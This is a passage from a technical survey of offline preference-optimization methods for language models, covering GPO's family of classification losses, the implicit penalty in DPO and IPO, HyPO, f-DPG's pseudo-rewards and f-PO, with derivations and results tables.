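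All the training used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. Pipano and colleagues expect the same trends with full fine-tuning but did not test it. They also did not compare SquaredPO with the simpler remedy of adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) added such a loss to a variant of DPO and saw little decline in the preferred responses' likelihood. It had no run without the added loss, so it does not show how large the decline would otherwise have been.

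## GPO: what an offline preference loss actually penalizes

f-DPO changes the divergence and keeps DPO's logistic loss, −log σ. Generalized Preference Optimization (GPO) does the opposite. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, keep DPO's log-ratios and change the loss applied to them. They also show that an *offline* method, one that trains only on stored responses, applies a different penalty from the KL penalty in its derivation.

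### One family of losses

Let ρ = log u_w − log u_l be the log-ratio gap between a preferred and a rejected response. DPO minimizes the average of −log σ(βρ), which is ordinary logistic regression with βρ as the score. A positive score means that the model has classified the pair correctly, relative to the reference policy. Statistics offers many other losses for two-way classification, and GPO accepts any suitable one:

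average of ℓ(βρ) over the stored pairs.

Tang and colleagues call this loss f, but it is unrelated to the generator of an f-divergence, so we write ℓ instead. They require ℓ to be convex with a negative slope at zero, so that training starts by widening the gap in favor of the preferred response.

| Loss | ℓ(z) | Method | ℓ″(0)/∣ℓ′(0)∣ | Push left at z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−z)) | DPO | ½ | 24% |
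| Squared | (z − 1)² | IPO | 1 | −100% |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | SLiC | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | new | 1 | 14% |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − z)² | new | 1 | 0 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^z)² | new | ½ | 10% |

The last column gives the loss's slope at z = 2 as a share of its slope at zero. The Savage loss is not convex, since it flattens out for badly misranked pairs. The SLiC row covers only part of that method. According to *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025), the original adds a supervised term and compares the two responses' probabilities without dividing by the reference policy's.

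DPO's equivalence argument applies to every loss in the GPO family. Minimizing a GPO loss gives the same policy as fitting a reward by minimizing ℓ on the same comparisons, then maximizing that reward under a reverse KL penalty. The choice of ℓ therefore determines how comparisons translate into rewards. The logistic loss recovers the Bradley–Terry reward, which has no upper limit. The squared loss gives a reward proportional to a response's average chance of beating another response from the data, so this reward does have an upper limit.

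### The penalty inside the loss

While the gaps are small, a Taylor expansion splits the loss into parts:

average of ℓ(βρ) ≈ ℓ(0) + ℓ′(0)β · (average of ρ) + ½ℓ″(0)β² · (average of ρ²).

Because ℓ′(0) is negative, the first-order term favours making preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. The second-order term penalizes the square of the gap, which pulls the two ratios in each pair back together.

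Completing the square shows that, near z = 0, every loss with ℓ″(0) > 0 behaves like IPO with β multiplied by the value in the fourth column of the table. For example, DPO at β = 0.1 behaves like IPO at β = 0.05. The hinge loss has no second-order term, so its regularization comes entirely from the kink at z = 1.

Once βρ is no longer small, the tail of the loss matters more. The slopes of the logistic, exponential and Savage losses shrink but never reach zero, so training keeps widening the gap, but more and more slowly. The hinge and truncated quadratic losses stop widening it at βρ = 1, and the squared loss narrows it if βρ exceeds 1.

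### When every judge agrees

The squared loss came from a problem with DPO that Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, identified. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and every judge prefers the first. The Bradley–Terry model can produce a 100% preference only with an infinite reward difference, and an infinite reward overwhelms any penalty. DPO's best policy therefore never gives the second response, however large β is. Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), gives the first response a probability of σ(1/β), which is 73% at β = 1 and 52.5% at β = 10. (Their own penalty strength τ is half of GPO's β.)

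They also trained small policies on three responses, where a beat b, b beat c and a beat c, once each. After 18,000 steps, the DPO policy always chose a, at every penalty strength they tried. Tang and colleagues extended the test to all six losses. At β = 1, the logistic, exponential and Savage losses led the policy to choose only a, and the other three did not. The squared loss has its exact minimum where the probabilities of a, b and c are (0.56, 0.29, 0.15). Gradient descent on the hinge loss from a uniform start stops at about (0.67, 0.24, 0.09).

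Small samples of judges often agree unanimously even when people in general don't. If 80% of judges prefer one response, three judges will all give the same answer 52% of the time, and with only one judge the label is always unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF suffers less because reward models underfit such data and never assign the infinite rewards needed to fit it exactly. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this accidental protection. Still, a language model shares its parameters across thousands of prompts, so contradictory labels on similar pairs can limit the gaps, and Tang and colleagues found that the logistic loss behaved reasonably on real data.

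*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that IPO exaggerates close preferences and understates clear ones because it sets the same target gap for every pair. The target is the same for each label, but when labels for a pair disagree, the squared loss is minimized at a smaller gap. If 80% of labels favour one of two responses, that gap is 0.6/β, compared with 1/β for a unanimous preference.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that the loss on a pair can also be zero while the model still ranks the pair wrongly, because the target is a shift from the reference policy's ranking. If the reference policy makes the rejected response ten times as likely as the preferred one, the IPO loss at β = 1 reaches zero when the rejected response is still 3.7 times as likely. At β = 0.1, the target shift is large enough to overcome a 22,000-fold difference, but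 two long responses can easily differ by more than that.

### Similar results at different penalty strengths

If the tail of a loss determines how strongly the loss restrains the model, tuning β should remove much of the difference between losses. Tang and colleagues tested this on a dataset of summaries with human preferences. An 11-billion-parameter "gold" preference model relabelled the data, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and then judged the results. Tang and colleagues trained much smaller T5 models with each of the six losses over a wide range of β, saving checkpoints during training. They compared the models' summaries with those of a policy trained directly against the gold model.

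For every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as KL(π‖π_ref) grew. The six curves peaked at similar win rates and similar KL distances. The best β was around 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and around 10 for most of the others. At large β, KL was lowest with the squared and truncated quadratic losses, higher with the hinge loss, and highest with the logistic, exponential and Savage losses.

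This order matches the tails of the losses better than it matches the expansion around zero. Based on curvature at zero, the exponential loss would be expected to restrain the model as much as the squared loss, and the hinge loss to restrain it least. So the expansion explains where the penalty comes from but is a poor guide to setting β.

In a second test, the models were trained on the original human labels. PaLM 2, a Google language model, then compared 2,000 of their summaries with the starting model's. Almost all the losses did best with β between 0.1 and 1, again with similar peaks, and the models were close to even when compared with each other at β = 0.1. The tenfold difference in the best β did not clearly reappear. The evidence that the losses perform about equally well is stronger than the evidence for any rule for converting β between them. Both tests used small models on one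 task.

Agarwal and colleagues reached a different result on a summarization benchmark, where the squared loss beat the logistic loss. They also prove a bound on how far the trained policy can be from the ideal one. The bound shrinks as the curvature of the loss increases, which favours the squared loss because its curvature is constant. But each loss has its own ideal policy, so being closer to it doesn't make the answers better. One term in the bound also grows as e^R, where R is the largest log-ratio gap allowed, and at R = 20 this factor is nearly 500 million. Given the sweeps by Tang and colleagues, a difference in performance between two losses means little unless β is tuned separately for each.

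*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) describes a further problem with comparing losses at the same β. The parameter sets both the size of the gap that satisfies the loss and the size of the gradient. At the start of training, the gradient with respect to ρ is −β/2 for DPO and −2/β for IPO in its original form, (ρ − 1/β)². Cutting β tenfold therefore makes DPO's first gradient ten times smaller and IPO's ten times larger. Optimizers that rescale their steps, such as Adam, cancel much of this effect.

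### The same penalty on different responses

Papers such as *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) still commonly describe DPO as having an implicit KL penalty of strength β. Tang and colleagues show that if two responses are sampled from the current policy and held fixed, the gradient of the offline penalty ρ² points, on average, in the same direction as the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref). The offline loss therefore penalizes the same quantity as KL, but on responses stored earlier rather than on those the model gives now.

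The two penalties nearly coincide, up to a constant factor, if the stored responses came from the reference policy and the model has not moved far from it. Suppose two responses start at 50% each and move to 55% and 45%. KL is then 0.005 nats, and the average of ½ρ² over pairs drawn from the reference policy is 0.010. This factor of two holds generally for small changes, and adjusting β can compensate for it. It does not hold for large changes. If the probabilities move to 99.9% and 0.1%, KL is 0.69 nats, while the average of ½ρ² is 11.9.

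Tang and colleagues also built an example in which reducing the squared penalty need not reduce KL. The reference policy is a mixture of three bell curves, the stored data come from three narrower peaks in other places, and the model can only shift the reference distribution left or right by an amount c. Both penalties are zero at c = 0, but the squared penalty has other local minima far away, where gradient descent could get stuck. They found such a case within five random draws. The problem matters less for language models because preference training starts at the reference policy, where both penalties are zero.

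Tang and colleagues' measurements on summaries are more informative. At large β, KL and the squared penalty rose together, but at small β their relation became erratic. Where they rose together, KL went from about 0.3 to 32 nats and the squared penalty from about 0.03 to 3.2. Both grew about a hundredfold, with KL about ten times larger throughout, although the paper describes the change in KL as an order of magnitude more drastic. For small policy changes and data from the reference policy, KL should have been half the squared penalty. It was probably larger because much of the policy's movement was on responses unlike those in the dataset, where the offline loss applies no direct penalty.

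*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proves that DPO finds the closest fit to the true preference probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the dataset. If the model can't fit every pair, collecting more copies of some comparisons changes the policy, even though the preferences are the same.

### Responses missing from the data

The preference pairs in DPO's dataset don't determine how much probability other responses should get, and changing the loss function ℓ doesn't fix this. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that IPO has the same problem. The analysis of likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* covers DPO, IPO and SLiC.

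Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that this gap can leave KL(π‖π_ref) unbounded, even when the policy's implied rewards are nearly right on everything the reference policy produces. Suppose two stored responses have equal rewards, β is 0.1, and the implied reward of each is too low by 0.1. Each then gets only 37% of the probability it should have, and the other 63% goes to a third response. If the reference policy gives that third response zero probability, KL is infinite. Real language models give every text some probability, but KL is still about 8 nats if the reference probability of the third response is one in a million.

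Reinforcement learning has a partial safeguard here because it measures KL on the model's own samples. If the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the best policy has a KL of at most 2R/β. But as both Song and colleagues and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* note, a limit on KL still allows very large ratios on individual responses.

Song and colleagues therefore add the missing penalty to DPO. Their method, HyPO, computes the usual loss on stored pairs, then has the model generate new responses and applies a reverse KL penalty to them. The new responses don't require labels or a reward model. They tested HyPO on TL;DR summaries with two sizes of Pythia model, and GPT-4 judged the results.

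| Model | Method | Win rate | KL(π‖π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The drop in KL is far larger than the variation between the three random seeds. But the table has only one DPO result for each model, so it doesn't show whether DPO with a larger β could have reached the same KL and win rate. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 8.10 on MT-Bench before this training, 8.09 after HyPO and 7.75 after DPO, so HyPO kept the score about level while DPO lowered it. On AlpacaEval 2, both methods raised the model's length-corrected win rate, from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO.

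Generating new responses during training loses some of the compute savings of offline training. Forward KL doesn't require new responses because it is an average over the reference policy's responses, which a developer can generate once and reuse. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses forward KL for this reason. But forward KL barely increases when rare responses become common, so it adds little protection where the offline loss is already weak.

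### Changing the loss and the divergence together

GPO varies ℓ and f-DPO varies f, and the two changes combine into one loss:

average of ℓ(βf′(u_w) − βf′(u_l)).

The derivation has the same two steps. The classification loss first determines the rewards implied by the comparisons, and the generator then determines the best policy for those rewards. The generator must still meet the exact condition given by Pipano and colleagues.

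Each entry in the next table is the calculated probability of response A at the minimum of the loss. The two responses, A and B, are equally likely under the reference policy, and β = 1.

| Loss and divergence | Every judge prefers A | 80% of judges prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, reverse KL (DPO) | 100% | 80% |
| Logistic, forward KL | 100% | 76% |
| Logistic, Jensen–Shannon | 100% | 90% |
| Squared, reverse KL (IPO) | 73% | 65% |
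| Squared, forward KL | 71% | 64% |
| Squared, Jensen–Shannon | 85% | 75% |

When every judge prefers A to B, the logistic loss implies an infinite reward difference, and every divergence in the table then gives B zero probability. Changing the divergence therefore doesn't help, and a developer who wants β to still have an effect on such data has to change the loss ℓ. When judges disagree, the loss and the divergence both affect the result, although the Jensen–Shannon rows look aggressive partly because that penalty is half as strong at the same β.

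The result of training that stops early can still depend heavily on the divergence, because B's probability must fall much further under reverse KL than under forward KL to reach the same margin.

*DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2025) proves that the penalty and the final loss can vary independently for Bregman divergences, another family that includes reverse KL but not the other two penalties in the table. The theory allows non-convex losses such as Savage but excludes losses that rise again after their minimum, such as IPO's, even though that rise stops IPO's gaps from growing.

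A few methods already change both the loss and the penalty. *SquareχPO* (2025) combines a squared loss with χPO's chi-squared-plus-KL penalty to make training more robust to corrupted labels and protect labelers' privacy. The chi-squared term also allows χPO's performance guarantee to hold when the stored responses cover only the policy χPO is compared with, while DPO's guarantee requires them to cover every policy that training could produce.

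## Training toward an explicit target: f-DPG and f-PO

Changing the penalty changes both the best policy and, as GX-Chen and colleagues point out, the divergence that training implicitly minimizes. With f-DPG, a method from Go and colleagues, the target and the divergence can be chosen separately. It starts from an explicit target distribution p and trains the model to minimize any chosen f-divergence to p. It generalizes distributional policy gradients (DPG), a 2019 method that uses only forward KL.

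### Three kinds of target

Go and colleagues build every target by reweighting the reference policy.

| Target | Weight of a text y | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | π_ref(y) · b(y), where b(y) is 1 if y passes a test and 0 if it fails | Every text contains the word "amazing" |
| Reward-tilted | π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) | Texts have positive sentiment |
| Moment-matched | π_ref(y) · exp(λ₁φ₁(y) + λ₂φ₂(y) + …) | Half of all biographies are about women |

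In a moment-matched target, each φ measures a feature of the text, and the developer chooses the λs so that each feature has the desired average. If 20% of the reference policy's biographies are about women and the goal is 50%, λ is log 4, which multiplies the odds that a biography is about a woman by four. A reward that scores one text at a time can't express this goal directly, because the goal applies to the whole distribution of biographies.

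For right-or-wrong rewards, the reward-tilted target approaches the filtered one as β shrinks, but β must be smaller when the reference policy succeeds less often. GPT-2, which Go and colleagues mostly used, writes "amazing" in about one text per thousand and "Wikileaks" in about eight per million. At β = 0.1, 96% of texts from the tilted target would contain "amazing", but only 15% would contain "Wikileaks". Dymetman therefore recommends starting from the desired success rate and working out β from it.

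Reverse KL can't be used with the filtered target, because a language model gives every text some probability, including texts the target gives zero, and this makes the divergence infinite. Forward KL, total variation and Jensen–Shannon can still be used. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) uses f-DPG with alpha-divergences to train toward filtered targets, including in theorem proving.

### The gradient as a reward

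Write t(y) = π(y)/p(y) for the ratio between the model's probability and the target's. (The ratio u in earlier sections had the reference policy in the denominator.) The gradient of the divergence takes three steps:

1. By definition, D_f(π, p) = Σ p(y) f(t(y)).
2. Differentiating with respect to the model's parameters gives Σ p(y) f′(t(y)) ∇π(y)/p(y), and p(y) cancels to leave Σ f′(t(y)) ∇π(y).
3. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, this equals the average of f′(t(y)) ∇log π(y) over texts drawn from π.

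If the target gives a text zero probability, t is infinite and f′(t) means the limit f′(∞).

The third step makes the method practical, because training can draw samples from the model but usually not from the target. It also makes each step toward the target the same as a step of reinforcement learning with −f′(t(y)) as the reward, because the gradient of an average reward is the average of r(y) ∇log π(y). Go and colleagues call this reward the *pseudo-reward*. Unlike an ordinary reward, it changes as the model changes. Once the model matches the target, every text has the same pseudo-reward and the average gradient is zero.

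Applying this to reverse KL and the reward-tilted target gives back standard reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Here f′(t) = log t + 1, and the pseudo-reward is

r(y)/β − log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log Z − 1,

where Z is the target's normalizer. The last two terms are constants and have no effect on the average gradient. Multiplying the rest by β gives r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), the usual penalized reward.

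The same derivation works for a penalty toward the reference policy, with u in place of t. The correct amount to subtract from each sample's reward is βf′(u), which is easy to confuse with the sample's own contribution to the divergence, f(u)/u. For reverse KL, f′(u) and f(u)/u differ only by a constant. For Jensen–Shannon, a token that has become 100 times less likely has f(u)/u = 64, and subtracting this pushes its probability down further. Its f′(u) is −3.9, and subtracting that pushes the probability back up. This may be another reason why PPO was unstable with forward KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, who attributed the instability to the value function.

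Go and colleagues measure the divergence with the model as the first argument. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) studies both argument orders for the reward-tilted target. Swapping the order only changes the generator, so both orders give the same family of losses.

The printed f-DPG algorithm adds f′(t) ∇log π(y) to the parameters, which would move the model away from the target. The update should subtract this term.

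### The baseline and the normalizer

Gradient estimates from samples are noisy. A standard remedy is to subtract a constant, the *baseline*, from every pseudo-reward. This doesn't change the average gradient, because ∇log π(y) averages to zero under π. Subtracting a baseline B is also equivalent to adding B(t − 1) to the generator, which leaves the divergence unchanged.

Go and colleagues use a moving average of past pseudo-rewards as the baseline. Forward KL doesn't need one, since its pseudo-reward p(y)/π(y) always averages 1. In their tests, the baseline helped reverse KL the most.

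The pseudo-reward also depends on Z, the sum of the target's weights over all possible texts. If P(y) is the weight, then

Z = average of P(y)/π(y) over y drawn from π.

Every sample therefore gives an unbiased estimate of Z, and f-DPG averages these estimates throughout training. Go and colleagues checked this on a reward-tilted target for the word "amazing", where they could calculate Z exactly. The estimate converged to the exact value, and training with the exact value instead did not significantly change the results.

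Only some divergences need an accurate Z. Under reverse KL, Z adds a constant that the baseline removes. Under forward KL, Z only scales the gradient, which acts like a change in the learning rate. For total variation, an error in Z changes which texts count as too likely, and for Jensen–Shannon it changes how strongly training favours one text over another.

When the model answers prompts, each prompt has its own target and its own Z, which makes estimation harder. This problem arises in *LAD* (2026), which trains models for reasoning by matching the policy to a distribution that favours responses with higher *advantage*, meaning a better reward than expected. The method involves two normalizers that are intractable for a language model.

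### Four pseudo-rewards

The next table gives the calculated pseudo-reward for a text whose probability under the model is lower than under the target, higher, or positive where the target's is zero. The pseudo-reward at π = p is set to zero so that the rows are comparable.

| Divergence | Pseudo-reward before the shift | Target 100 times the model | Model 100 times the target | Target zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
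| Forward KL | p/π | 99 | −0.99 | −1 |
| Reverse KL | log(p/π) − 1 | 4.6 | −4.6 | −∞ |
| Total variation | ½ if p > π, −½ if p < π | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(1 + p/π) − log 2 | 3.9 | −0.68 | −0.69 |

Total variation has no value at π = p, so its row is unshifted.

Forward KL gives very large rewards to texts the model underproduces and almost no penalty to texts it overproduces. The large rewards make its gradient noisy. Suppose log(p/π) is normally distributed across the model's samples with a standard deviation of 3. The pseudo-reward then has a standard deviation of 3 under reverse KL and about 90 under forward KL. Under forward KL, the median pseudo-reward is about 0.01 while the mean is 1, so a few rare texts determine most of the gradient.

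Reverse KL has the opposite problem. Its penalty grows without limit as the target's probability approaches zero, so the model quickly learns to avoid whole regions of text. Go and colleagues link this to the loss of diversity they saw.

The total variation pseudo-reward depends only on whether π or p is larger, not on the size of the mismatch. This makes it robust to outliers but noisy near the target, where a tiny change in probability is enough to flip it between ½ and −½. The other three pseudo-rewards become nearly constant there, so their noise fades.

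Go and colleagues recommend the Jensen–Shannon divergence as a reasonable default because its pseudo-reward is smooth, never falls below −0.69, and grows only logarithmically for texts to which the model assigns too little probability.

The size of a pseudo-reward isn't a problem by itself. When training toward a filtered target begins, the model is the reference policy, so p/π is zero for every text that fails the test and the same number for every text that passes (1,000 for "amazing"). Subtracting an exact baseline then makes the forward KL, total variation and Jensen–Shannon pseudo-rewards proportional to each other, and Adam, the optimizer used in these experiments, largely cancels differences in scale. The divergences start to train the model differently only once it has changed some passing texts' probabilities more than others'.

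None of them can help if the model never samples a passing text. GPT-2 would have to write about 125,000 texts, on average, to produce one that mentions Wikileaks.

### Results on thirteen tasks

Go and colleagues tested the four divergences on thirteen tasks, mostly with the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and texts of up to 40 tokens.

The sentiment task used a reward-tilted target with β = 0.1, where the reward was the log of a classifier's probability that the text was positive. This multiplies each text's reference probability by the classifier's probability to the tenth power, so a text rated 50% positive gets about a thousandth of the weight of one rated 100%. Reverse KL, which here is ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, produced the most positive texts and moved furthest from the reference policy. It did best when scored by reverse KL but did not reduce the other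 three divergences. Each of the other methods reduced all four, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall.

| Trained with | Entropy | Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) | Perplexity (lower is more fluent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 159.1 | 0.62 | 58.9 |
| Total variation | 157.6 | 0.65 | 59.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 158.0 | 0.64 | 59.7 |
| Reverse KL | 151.0 | 0.70 | 53.2 |

Reverse KL has the lowest entropy, but the gap of 7 or 8 nats is no larger than the reported standard deviations. The self-BLEU gap is clearer, at five or more times its standard deviation of 0.01. Reverse KL scored best on perplexity, which measures how hard the texts are for a separate language model to predict. This fits a model that produces a safe subset of the target.

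Eight tasks required a specific word to appear in the text. There were four words, each with a filtered and a reward-tilted target. Forward KL performed worst of the four divergences on these tasks, even when Go and colleagues scored the models by forward KL. Models trained with it used the required word 45% of the time, compared with 60% for total variation and 66% for Jensen–Shannon. Reverse KL also reached 60%, though it could be used only with the tilted targets. Text diversity did not differ significantly among the four methods on these tasks.

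Forward KL did poorly even though Go and colleagues had chosen the training settings to suit it. They attribute its failure to noisy pseudo-rewards. Larger batches reduced the noise, but forward KL still did worse than the others, so noise at ordinary batch sizes can't be the whole explanation.

Two tasks used moment-matched targets. In one, the model had to write scientist biographies, half of them about women, and reverse KL did best, with lower entropy. In the other, GPT-2 had to write about Muslims with as much regard as it showed Christians, as scored by a classifier. The ratio of the two scores rose from 0.68 to 0.80 on average, closing a little over a third of the gap. Total variation did poorly on this task. The reference policy was already close to the target, and total variation's pseudo-reward flips back and forth when the two are close.

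The last two tasks had prompts. A small T5 model wrote news summaries that had to name at least four people, places or other entities, all found in the article. A 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo model completed Python functions that had to run without an error. On both tasks, Jensen–Shannon got the model closer to the target than forward KL did. The summaries also became more similar to human-written ones, although no human-written summaries were used in training.

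Across the tasks, forward KL tended toward low alignment and high diversity, and reverse KL toward high alignment and low diversity. In every comparison that Go and colleagues plotted, Jensen–Shannon was on the *Pareto frontier*, meaning that no other method beat it on both alignment and entropy. This is a modest result, because only three other methods could have beaten it, but no other method was on the frontier every time.

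When the sentiment task was repeated with larger versions of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters, alignment improved steadily with size and the order of the divergences stayed roughly the same. It is uncertain whether that order holds for current models and long answers. The ratio of whole-text probabilities, p/π, is a product over tokens, so it usually varies far more for a 1,000-token answer than for a 40-token text. This should hurt forward KL the most.

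### When the model can represent the target

Go and colleagues compared the divergences in a case where the model could represent its target exactly. They took a copy of GPT-2 already fine-tuned on film reviews and trained it to match the original GPT-2, which has the same architecture.

Reverse KL, total variation and Jensen–Shannon all made quick progress. Reverse KL lost a lot of entropy early but recovered it and converged to the target. Forward KL progressed much more slowly, and its total variation distance from the target even increased. Since all four had the same optimum, these differences must come from training.

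Reverse KL's low diversity in the main experiments therefore seems to depend partly on the model's inability to match those targets. Dymetman calls this the *misspecification gap*, and distinguishes it from the *optimization gap* between the best policy the model can represent and the one that training finds. Both gaps can affect the result. In the earlier three-token example, reinforcement learning with a small β ended at a total variation of about 0.67 from the filtered target, while another policy of the same kind reached 0.37. Training could also collapse even when the policy class contained the target, so a recovery like GPT-2's isn't guaranteed in other settings.

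Forward KL's failure reflects how f-DPG estimates the gradient more than the divergence itself. The target in this test was GPT-2, so training could have used samples drawn directly from it. Minimizing forward KL would then be ordinary supervised fine-tuning on those samples, without the ratios p/π and the noise they cause. A developer can do the same for any filtered target by sampling from the reference policy and keeping the texts that pass the filter, though for "amazing" this means discarding 999 out of 1,000. Forward KL is a poor choice when all the samples have to come from the current model, but these experiments don't rule it out when samples from the target are available.

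### f-PO: matching the target without sampling from the model

f-DPG needs a target it can compute and a steady supply of new samples. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *f-PO*, match a target using stored responses instead. Their target is DPO's optimal policy, π* = π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z.

The method compares small groups of responses, so that Z cancels:

1. Draw K responses to a prompt from the reference policy, and let g(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). If the model equals π*, then g(y) is the reward r(y) minus a constant.
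2. Turn the K values of g into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Do the same with the K rewards. The constant cancels.
3. Minimize the f-divergence between the two sets of probabilities.

Han and colleagues prove that, as K grows, this loss approaches an f-divergence between versions of the model and the target that are both adjusted for β. But K doesn't have to be large for the target to be correct. With exact rewards, π* makes the loss zero even for pairs (K = 2), because g and r then have the same differences between responses.

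Most preference datasets have no rewards, only a winner and a loser. Han and colleagues then replace the reward-based probabilities with 1 − ε for the winner and ε for the loser, where ε is a small number such as 0.001. If q = σ(g(y_w) − g(y_l)) is the model's implied chance that the winner beats the loser, the loss is

(1− ε) f(q/(1 − ε)) + ε f((1 − q)/ε).

This is the f-divergence between two Bernoulli distributions, one with the model's preference probability and one with the label's. The generator −log u gives DPO as ε goes to zero, while u log u gives EXO, a method published in 2024. In the terms used here, DPO minimizes forward KL to the target and EXO minimizes reverse KL, though Han and colleagues swap the two names. This is compatible with DPO's reverse KL penalty because the penalty defines π*, while forward KL measures how well the model fits the preferences that π* implies.

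### How the labels change the target

*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* argues that when labels replace rewards, the pairwise loss is no longer guaranteed to have π* as its minimum. Its example is Jeffrey's divergence, the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. The size of the effect can be calculated for a case where 80% of judges prefer response A to response B, each label comes from one judge, and ε = 0.001.

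| Divergence | Chance that A beats B at the minimum of the loss |
|---|---|
| Forward KL (DPO) | 80% |
| Alpha, α = 0.99 | 80% |
| Jeffrey | 92% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 94% |
| Alpha, α = 0.1 | 98% |
| Reverse KL (EXO) | 98% |

Alpha near 0 approximates reverse KL, and alpha near 1 approximates forward KL. Only forward KL averages the labels. Reverse KL averages their log-odds, and because each label is close to certain, this turns a moderate majority into an overwhelming one. The model then concentrates its probability on the favoured response because of the hard labels, not the target.

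Smoothing also gives the loss a finite optimum. When every judge prefers A, the loss is smallest at q = 1 − ε for every divergence in the table, where the gap in g is about 6.9. IPO also has a finite optimum, but standard DPO, with ε = 0, does not. The pairwise f-PO loss depends only on the log-ratio gap, as the GPO losses do, so it also leaves the probability of other responses undetermined.

### f-PO's results

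Han and colleagues first compared divergences on Pythia 2.8B, using the TL;DR summaries and the helpful part of the HH dialogues. GPT-4 judged the responses. An alpha-divergence with α = 0.1 did best, and they used it to represent f-PO. On TL;DR, it beat the starting model 84% of the time, compared with 83% for EXO and 57% for DPO.

The advantage over DPO was also large on the dialogues, but much of it disappeared in a later rerun by Kim, Bae and colleagues, who wrote the critique of the pairwise loss. They trained every method from the same starting model, while Han and colleagues took their DPO and EXO results from the EXO paper.

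| Loss | Original: wins against starting model | Rerun: wins against starting model | Rerun: wins against preferred reply | Rerun: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (forward KL) | 58.0% | 71.5% | 48.5% | 2.80 |
| EXO (reverse KL) | 73.0% | 70.5% | 49.5% | 2.32 |
| Alpha, α = 0.1 | 80.5% | 75.5% | 52.0% | 2.30 |
| Jeffrey | – | 68.0% | 51.5% | 2.44 |
| Jensen–Shannon | – | 76.0% | 54.5% | 2.53 |

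The alpha-divergence led DPO by 22.5 points in the original and by 4 in the rerun. The original used 100 prompts, which gives a standard error of 4 or 5 points, and the rerun's small gaps are also within the noise. The tasks weren't identical, since the rerun used single-turn HH prompts, but a weak DPO baseline probably explains much of the original lead.

In the rerun, every alternative to DPO had lower entropy than DPO, and the losses that most exaggerate an 80% majority had the lowest. This fits the calculation above. In a separate test on TL;DR, using the older model GPT-J at a low temperature, f-PO with Jensen–Shannon instead had slightly higher entropy than DPO (0.302 against 0.276) and won more often. Han and colleagues measured quality but not diversity.

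The losses that Kim and colleagues propose have the same optimum as DPO and differ from it only in how much weight each pair gets in training. Their best version, which gives more weight to pairs the model already ranks confidently, had a win rate of 57% against the preferred replies and an entropy of 3.01, both better than DPO's. This is evidence that changing how a model is trained toward a target can help even when the target stays the same, though it comes from the group that proposed the method.

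Han and colleagues also tested f-PO with real reward scores in place of labels, using four responses per prompt. On TL;DR, the alpha-divergence won 87.5% of comparisons with the starting model, EXO 84.5% and DPO 70%. Against the human-preferred summaries, EXO won 64% and the alpha-divergence 60%. On the dialogues, the alpha-divergence won 85%, roughly matching the 86% of a much simpler method that samples 128 responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. That method needs no further training, but it takes far more computation for every answer.

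For larger models, Han and colleagues combined f-PO with SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy and uses the average log-probability per token plus a fixed margin. They trained base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The next table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2: SimPO | AlpacaEval 2: f-PO | Arena-Hard: SimPO | Arena-Hard: f-PO |
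|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral base | 21.5% | 23.7% | 16.6% | 16.8% |
| Mistral instruct | 32.1% | 32.9% | 21.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3 base | 22.0% | 23.5% | 23.4% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3 instruct | 44.7% | 45.3% | 33.8% | 33.5% |

Apart from the 4.8-point gain on Arena-Hard, the improvements are small, and Han and colleagues reported the best result over a range of alpha values. The best values were 0.925 for one model and 0.99 for the other three. At 0.99, the loss is almost the same as SimPO's, so large gains would be surprising. Label smoothing could account for some of the difference, but the comparison has no SimPO run with smoothed labels to test this.

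The best alpha thus moved from near the reverse KL end on Pythia to near the forward KL end on the larger models. Dropping the reference policy also removes the link to π*, which is defined in terms of π_ref. The benchmark gains are therefore evidence for a slightly different classification loss, and only weak evidence about which divergence best matches DPO's optimal policy.

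## Alpha-divergences between the two KL directions: α-DPG in theorem proving

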